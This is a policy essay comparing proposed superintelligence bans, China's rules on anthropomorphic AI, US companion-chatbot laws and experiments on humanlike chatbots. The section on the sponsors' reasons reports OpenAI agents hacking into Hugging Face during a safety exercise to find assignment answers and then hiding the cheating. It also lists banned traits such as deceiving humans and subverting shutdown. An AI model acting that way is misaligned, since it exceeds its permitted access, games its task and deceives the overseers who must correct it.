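The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Del Schlangen explains in the magazine Reason in November 2026 that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. Deployment includes using a system only inside the company that built it.

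One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The last may be resisting shutdown, since the sponsors singled out "subverting shutdown commands" in their announcement as an ability to ban.

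These traits have little to do with human resemblance. System B, the hypothetical specialist that is superb at designing viruses and poor at everything else, would fall well outside the human-performance test but would be covered by the trait about weapons. It is an unlikely route to superintelligence, because it can't plan, write software or improve itself. The weapons trait makes sense in the list only because the ability it describes is dangerous in itself. Although the bill's title is about superintelligence, much of its practical effect would therefore come from a list of dangerous capabilities.

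Some of the traits look very loosely defined, at least as Roll Call summarises them. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans. The birthday chatbot deceives users if it tells them that it missed them. A spam filter that updates itself when users correct it arguably modifies its own functions. Courts could exclude such products by requiring each listed trait to be a plausible step towards superintelligence in the particular system, but a developer facing prison might not want to rely on that.

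Banning systems that have any one of six traits increases false alarms. Suppose 10% of harmless systems have each trait, and the traits are independent of one another. The chance that a harmless system has none of the six is then 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the ban would cover the other 47%. In reality the traits overlap, since a model good enough at programming to hack into computers can probably help with AI research too. The share would therefore be between 10% and 47%. The benefit of such a list is that the ban covers a dangerous system if it has even one of the six traits.

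### The sponsors' reasons and the critics' charge

Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to building a machine that could act independently of human control once it becomes smarter than people. His office cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had recently escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its 1,000 agents had done. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that these agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise to find answers to their assignment, then tried to conceal the cheating. The sponsors also mention the use of AI to create new viruses, and argue that companies that once promised to halt development if safety fell behind have done nothing meaningful to keep their word.

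Some people inside the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the bill, arguing that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

The incidents the sponsors cite are good evidence for regulating dangerous abilities, so they support the list of precursor traits better than the definition of superintelligence, which draws the line at human performance. The OpenAI agents had to be good at hacking, coordinating and hiding what they did, but they didn't have to beat people at most cognitive tasks, and no test of general ability was needed to see that they were dangerous. The new viruses are an even clearer case, because a model like Evo 2 can design them without being able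 to hold a conversation.

That list is also the part of the bill most open to criticism. Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors wrote in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that the bill covers any system that can "automate" research, whatever the speed.

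The charge is hard to answer on the wording that Schlangen quotes. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has praised the medical breakthroughs AI could bring, but both could be true even if the bill banned every leading model. Supporters might accept that result, since they think current models are already escaping control, but then they should defend the bill as a ban on much of today's frontier AI. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reckless violations would be crimes, as would intentional ones.

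Other opponents care less about the drafting. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), said a ban on advances in AI would be a profound mistake because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, praised them for acting but wanted a more measured approach.

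By November Casar was promoting a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how that would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. Such a bill would cause fewer false alarms on weapons, deception and hacking, but its drafters would have to decide how much help from AI makes ordinary research count as self-improvement.

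Britain has had a similar argument. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach.

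### A bill that defines superintelligence but regulates by compute

A year before Sanders and Casar's bill, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938). The bill opens by referring to AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", and it defines superintelligence. Its duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and neither the opening reference nor the definition affects who must comply.

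Those developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for the compute threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the bill's referral to committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action.

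To count as superintelligence under S.2938, a system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and must potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to meet all three requirements. The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act repeats much of the wording about human performance but omits the other two requirements.

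Requiring all three characteristics makes the definition much narrower. If 10% of harmless systems had each characteristic, independently of the others, only 0.1% would have all three, compared with 47% in the six-trait example. But the requirement can also exclude dangerous systems. A system that matched people at everything and worked on its own for months would not qualify if it couldn't modify itself.

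The Hawley–Blumenthal definition only guides research, so it can miss some systems without doing much harm. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and would draw up options for dealing with it, possibly including nationalisation. The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that answers in French when told to use English. This breadth does little harm in a category of test data, though it would be absurd as grounds for imprisoning someone.

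The table compares the human-performance tests in the two bills with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. It leaves out the separate disempowerment test.

| Text | Comparison with people | Range | Other requirements | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Signatories want a prohibition |
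| S.2938 | Matches or exceeds human performance | Most domains or tasks | Autonomy and potential self-modification | Government research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsors' summary | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks | None | Ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as introduced | Exceeds human performance | Most domains or tasks | None | Ban |

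A system that was as good as people at most tasks, but no better, would meet the summary's definition but not the introduced bill's or the statement's. The statement has the highest threshold and is the only one of the four to specify which humans AI is compared with.

### Measuring a system against people

Any test of this kind depends on which people the examiner chooses to compare the AI with. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 proposal that rates performance and generality separately, uses a scale that starts at about the level of an unskilled person, rises to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and ends at systems that outperform everyone. Every level is a comparison with "human" performance, so a court applying the Sanders–Casar bill would have to choose among them, unless the new department did so first.

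The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose an examiner lists 20 tasks and a model beats skilled people at 12 of them, or 60%. It exceeds human performance at most tasks, so it counts as superintelligent. A second examiner thinks the eight tasks it failed, such as remembering a conversation from last month or following a diagram, are too broad, and divides each into three. If the model fails all 24 new tasks, it has beaten people at 12 out of 36, or 33%, and the same model no longer counts as superintelligent. There is no objective list of cognitive tasks, so lawyers could argue indefinitely about which ones to count.

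*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult and takes its list of tasks from an established theory of human intelligence. It tests ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

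A published list with fixed weights would give examiners the same test, but the score would be a poor guide to danger. A model with full marks in everything except long-term memory would score 90% and count as less than human, even if it could break into a power company's network. A better memory would add 10 points whether or not it made the model better at hacking. The skills that worry lawmakers also carry little weight within the ten abilities. Virology, for example, is a small part of general knowledge. The theory behind the list is meant to describe how human minds differ from one another rather than what a machine could do with its strengths.

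Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so its test is how well a system does people's jobs. Under the *Definition of AGI* test, a single serious gap in memory or perception would disqualify the model. Someone who used the median person as the standard might have decided some time ago that AGI had arrived.

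Under the sponsors' summary, a model that matched people across a broad range of tasks would be illegal, so a company that called its own model AGI could be giving prosecutors evidence. The human-performance test in the bill as introduced covers only models that exceed people at most tasks. AI companies now have a commercial reason to describe their models as close to human or beyond, but if that description could lead to a prison sentence, they would have a strong reason to favour the most demanding definition available. They could then cite a weakness in remembering conversations or reading diagrams as proof that a model was not superintelligent. The ban would still cover a model that was good at hacking, but through the list of precursor traits rather than the comparison with people.

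## Laws triggered by humanlike conversation

Several laws triggered by an AI's humanlike manner are already in force, while the bans on superintelligence are only proposals. The most detailed of these laws is China's Interim Measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies on 10 April. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, and the EU requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI.

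### What China's Measures cover

The Measures cover services that simulate a person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The service must also be open to the public in China, so a company's in-house chatbot would probably be exempt.

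Personality and communication style are both part of a humanlike manner. "Thinking patterns" sounds more like a humanlike process, but the definition concerns what a service simulates, so officials don't have to look inside the model. Almost any modern chatbot arguably meets this half of the definition, so whether a service is covered depends mostly on the other half. A hotel chatbot that apologises for losing a reservation expresses something like emotion, but the guest talks to it once. The birthday chatbot is an obvious target because it talks to the same person every day.

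The Measures exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if the service doesn't involve ongoing emotional interaction. This condition appears in the full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents the exemption as a blanket one for task-oriented applications. Under the full text, a maths tutoring app that also offers pupils ongoing emotional interaction would still be covered. The exemption doesn't narrow what the Measures cover, since services without such interaction never met the definition, but it does reassure companies that make ordinary office software.

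### What providers have to do

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, providers must repeat, in a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the replies come from software. They must also let users leave as soon as they ask, and must not try to prolong the conversation.

Providers also have to watch for distress. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or is losing a lot of money, the provider must step in and alert the user's guardian or emergency contact, so providers must ask for details such as age and a contact at registration.

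Other duties address the cause of dependence more directly. A provider may not make it a goal of its service to replace social contact or induce addiction. Its chatbot may not indulge users so heavily that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. This prohibition could be hard to enforce, because an official would have to show that the chatbot's indulgence harmed those relationships.

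The two-hour reminder is easy to enforce but crude. Someone who talks to a virtual girlfriend for 90 minutes four times a day, or six hours in total, never gets one unless the provider notices signs of dependence, while a single chatbot session of two and a half hours triggers one.

The rules for minors are the strictest. Nobody may offer a virtual partner or virtual relative to a person under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display warnings and answer requests for help promptly.

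Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the Measures also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people and services for children. The Chinese government evidently doesn't consider a humanlike manner harmful in itself. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the central risk as "anthropomorphic inducement", in which the humanlike manner leads people into something. They place the Measures alongside other Chinese initiatives from the same weeks, including standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans.

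A provider must assess its service's safety and report to the provincial regulator when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The Measures also cover smaller services. A provider must do an assessment when it launches a service or adds humanlike features to an existing one, so even an app with 500 users should already have been assessed. The thresholds require another assessment once many more people are exposed, which makes sense if risk depends on exposure as well as hazard.

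The fines are trivial for a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities' power to shut down a service matters far more, as does app stores' duty to check a service's safety assessment before listing it.

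### How the scope narrowed

The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered any product that simulated human traits and interacted emotionally with people, even if the interaction wasn't ongoing. It had no list of exempt services.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that the draft could cover nearly every public chatbot, since most can respond emotionally when a user prompts them. The draft also imposed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined. These extra duties suggest that the draft was also meant to cover services that weren't companions.

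They nevertheless doubted that the CAC wanted to regulate every chatbot so strictly. The draft would have required each user's separate consent before a company could train models on their conversations. Chinese companies generally use this data by default and let people opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, so the companies would have lost most of it. The final version relaxed this rule and several others, but tightened the rules on virtual partners for minors.

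| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Ongoing emotional interaction, with a list of exempt services |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
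| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| User thresholds for assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | Unchanged |
| Fines set by the Measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Human takeover was well meant, but Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Dropping the ban on imitating relatives allows a widow, for example, to talk to a chatbot modelled on her late husband. This would probably comfort some widows and keep others from spending time with people.

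The final text still doesn't say exactly when a conversation becomes emotional. While the draft was under discussion, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed counting an interaction as emotional if it met at least two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style".

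This is more precise, but it could discourage a useful safeguard. Suppose an AI office assistant with no empathetic style detects that a user is suicidal and replies with a crisis line number. It meets two of the three criteria because it has recognised an emotion and changed its reply in response. Unless the interaction also had to be ongoing, a company could avoid regulation by switching the detector off.

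Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also think the final definition needs work and suggest combining a general description with a list of examples. They criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people too simply and would take mental condition into account. The special mode currently covers a cheerful 17-year-old but not a severely depressed 35-year-old, who gets the same protections as adults in general.

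### What Chinese companies removed

Some of China's biggest AI companies responded by removing features from their general assistants. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let users build tutors, role-playing characters and companions with fixed personas (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Both companies took these features offline by 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June.

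The removals look partly like false alarms, because people also used the personas for language learning and writing (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots*, 2026). The rules may not have been the only reason for the removals. Doubao cited "product function adjustments", and an industry observer thought the companies might also be cutting back on features that made little money (Ma and Zhang, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, 2026). Agents that shop and make bookings, a separate product, stayed available, although unlike role-playing characters they can spend the user's money.

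Many users moved to other apps. Doubao gave people three months to transfer their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and the providers of several other chatbots reported an influx of users and began requiring identity checks, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). This may be a decent result for the regulator. Users are still attached to chatbots, but more of them now use apps whose providers can hardly deny that the Measures apply to them.

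### American laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in early 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition is based on what a system is capable of, a developer could make a companion chatbot without intending to.

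The law has three exemptions:

- Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.
- Video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.
- Stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses.

Because of the word "only", the first exemption is of little use to a general assistant, which can draft a spreadsheet formula and discuss a divorce in the same conversation. For this reason, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn about how broad the definition is in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

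The voice assistant exemption can also be hard to apply. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-east China who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and thanks it for the answer. If Chen lived in California, a court would have to decide whether the speaker sustains a relationship with her or she just has a habit. A speaker that remembers nothing and reads out forecasts probably qualifies for the exemption, even if she is fond of it.

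Most of SB 243's duties are light. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also say that the user is talking to an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

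The protections for minors depend on what the operator knows, so an operator that never asks users their age may avoid having to provide them. China closes this gap by requiring operators to identify minors, but this means collecting more personal data from everyone.

Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 injured users each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million, more than 300 times China's maximum fine. According to Singer and Sheehan, the main difference between the two systems is that China prescribes safeguards and sends officials to check them, while California leaves companies more freedom and lets users sue.

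New York's law, the first in the country on AI companions, took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so the definition is narrower than California's. The law exempts customer service bots, internal business tools and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must tell users every few hours that they are talking to an AI, even if users already know. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's law was the first of the two to include protections specifically for young people.

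Other states have since passed laws on disclosure and user safety, and California has added to its own. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

The federal GUARD Act, which is unrelated to the robotics bill of the same name, would go further by banning AI companions for minors. As introduced in October 2025, it defined a companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The full Senate and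 the House still had to approve it.

The bill would make it a crime for companies to offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or solicit self-harm. It would also require disclosure that a system is neither human nor a licensed professional. Its sponsors describe the scope of that duty differently. Hawley's office applies it to "AI chatbots", while Senator Warner's office (2026) applies it to "AI companions". The broader wording could cover every ordinary assistant in the country, but disclosure is easy enough that this would do little damage.

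### Telling people they are talking to software

An older California law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can avoid liability by disclosing the bot. The law defines a bot as an online account that runs with little or no human involvement, and it applies on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors.

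This law can cover a bot that has no warm voice or persona. An account that posts the same crude endorsement a thousand times could be covered if its owner wants readers to think a person wrote it. But a chatbot that poses as a human friend just to keep someone company wouldn't be, because nobody is selling anything or seeking a vote.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. It requires developers of systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, regardless of the platform's size or any intent to deceive. It exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime, and cases where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

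Under Article 50, how humanlike a system seems matters only because disclosure isn't required when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. A bank's telephone agent that hesitates and laughs like a person needs a disclosure, while a box labelled "machine translation" probably doesn't. SB 243's general disclosure duty similarly applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human.

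Humanlike conversation is close to an ideal trigger for laws against deception about identity, because a system can't pass for a person without resembling one. But disclosure doesn't address dependence very directly. People who download a companion app generally know it is software, and some become attached anyway.

### What the laws add to a humanlike manner

Each of these laws has a condition about the system's purpose or abilities, its users, or its reach, so sounding human is not enough to trigger any of them. Two of them don't require a humanlike manner.

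| Rule | Trigger | Main aims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Humanlike manner and ongoing emotional interaction; further duties for minors, older people and large services | Preventing dependence and harm to minors | In force since July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Humanlike responses and the ability to meet social needs; further duties for known minors | Preventing self-harm, harm to minors and deception | In force since early 2026 |
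| New York's companion law | Design for a sustained, humanlike relationship | Preventing deception and self-harm | In force since November 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Humanlike responses and design for companionship; ban applies to minors | Preventing harm to minors | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| California's bot law | Hidden automation used to sell or to influence votes, on large platforms | Preventing deception | In force since July 2019 |
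| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people, unless the AI is obvious | Preventing deception | Applies from August 2026 |

How humanlike a system seems predicts harm to minors less well than it predicts deception. Sexual material and encouragement of self-harm are dangerous to a 14-year-old mainly because of their content, although a friendly persona may make them more persuasive. The companion laws would not cover an image generator with no personality that produced sexual material, or a terse question-answering tool that gave instructions for self-harm.

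The Chinese and American companion laws refer to ongoing interaction or a sustained relationship, which is sensible because dependence takes time to develop. This wording also makes the laws harder to apply, because whether a relationship forms depends partly on the user.

### An assistant that some people treat as a friend

A hypothetical general assistant has 10 million monthly users, a polite, fairly plain manner, and a memory of earlier conversations. Its maker advertises it for writing emails and fixing code, but 3% of its users, or 300,000 people, talk to it most evenings about their lives. A companion app has 50,000 users, all of whom talk to it that way. The assistant therefore has six times as many users at risk of dependence, even though hardly anyone would call it a companion.

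SB 243 probably covers the assistant because the assistant can meet social needs, as it does for 300,000 people every evening, and isn't used only for productivity. The operator would need a suicide protocol for all 10 million users. Most of them will never need it, but it would rarely activate, so it wouldn't inconvenience them much.

New York's law probably doesn't cover the assistant because, although it remembers personal details and will discuss them, it doesn't ask emotional questions unprompted. Its maker could also claim the exemption for products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. If an update made the assistant ask unprompted questions like "How did you sleep after that argument?", the maker would lose the first defence, and its claim to the exemption would look weaker.

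Under China's Measures, the answer is less clear. A company could argue that it provides a work assistant and that some customers happen to confide in it. A regulator could reply that the exemption doesn't cover one that engages in ongoing emotional interaction. The companies behind Doubao and Qwen removed the personas but kept the assistants, which suggests they considered a plain assistant reasonably safe from the rules. But a user may still be able to type "be my older sister" and get much of the persona back.

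The classification would matter most under the GUARD Act. If the assistant counted as a companion, its maker would have to exclude all minors, including those who use it only for homework. Otherwise, a lonely 15-year-old could keep confiding in it every evening. The bill's focus on design supports the maker's case that the assistant isn't a companion, but a plaintiff or prosecutor might point to the memory feature. Under Article 50, by contrast, the maker has the same duty whoever confides in the assistant. It must ensure that people know the assistant is an AI, unless that is already obvious.

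Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators could target a type of behaviour instead of classifying whole products. The duties would then apply to the assistant's evening conversations but not to its work on spreadsheets. This would fit the danger of dependence better than any existing definition. But it would also require the company to monitor the emotional content of 10 million people's conversations to find the 300,000, and many of the other 9.7 million would reasonably object.

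## What experiments and case reports show about humanlike conversation

The companion laws assume that a chatbot's humanlike manner affects the people who use it. Researchers can test this by changing how a chatbot talks while keeping the underlying model the same, and by following users for weeks.

### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, separated manner from ability by giving the same model different instructions. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for research volunteers. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the AI as the person about half the time.

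The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The results cover 1,023 games.

| System | Persona | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
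| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When instructed to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people it was compared with. The same model was judged human in just over a third of games without those instructions. The persona raised that rate by 37 percentage points without making the model more capable. A law covering systems that can pass this test would therefore have to specify the instructions as well as the model.

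GPT-4o can write software and answer medical exam questions, but it did no better than the 1960s program ELIZA at imitating a person. The researchers didn't test GPT-4o with the persona, so its 21% may be well below the best score it could get.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Some correctly judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. A more capable model may therefore have to seem less capable than it is to pass as human.

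### What makes a chatbot seem human

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then explained what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire.

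Writing style also seems to matter more than a face or a name. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compares eight chatbot designs with different combinations of photo, name and style. A design with humanlike writing seemed about 0.4 standard deviations more human than one with a human photo and name but machine-like writing. Still, the differences between the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between the people, which a law about product design can't change.

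Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then ran an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version of GPT-4o had a human name and icon, used slang and emojis, varied the speed of its replies and asked warm follow-up questions. The least humanlike version was factual and neutral. Users rated the humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and their engagement with it was 0.25 standard deviations higher.

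Users didn't trust the more humanlike chatbot more. In a game with real rewards, each user decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the average amounts for the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. Users also rated the versions as about equally competent, which may be why trust didn't change. Humanlike design did raise self-reported trust in Brazil, and one version lowered it in Japan, but these estimates rest on about 100 people per version in each country.

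This is good evidence that a humanlike manner doesn't automatically produce misplaced trust. But people had little at stake in a chat about food, so someone asking about a diagnosis might react differently.

### Loneliness and attachment

Four minutes is too short for anyone to become dependent on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective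 Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were the least emotionally dependent on it, the opposite of what we would expect if a more humanlike voice caused dependence. On a scale of 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. People who used either voice were also slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale of 1 to 4. These differences are tiny, and dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45.

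Comparing people with equal usage probably makes the voices look better than they are, because the voices increased usage. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Whichever version they had, heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. If heavy use was harmful, an engaging voice could do damage by keeping people talking. The advantages of voice also disappeared among heavy users.

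Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but so did time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, isolated conversational manner more cleanly. They altered one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In a separate check with 297 people, the model's replies stayed coherent at every setting.

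They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five settings, from coldest to warmest, and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 |
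| Finding the AI engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | 0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The warm versions increased attachment but made no measurable difference to people's health. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only a very small average benefit or harm over a month. People felt better by 2.5 points right after talking to a warm version, but this improvement shrank over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness and even suicidal thoughts, so some people may benefit even though the average effect was close to zero.

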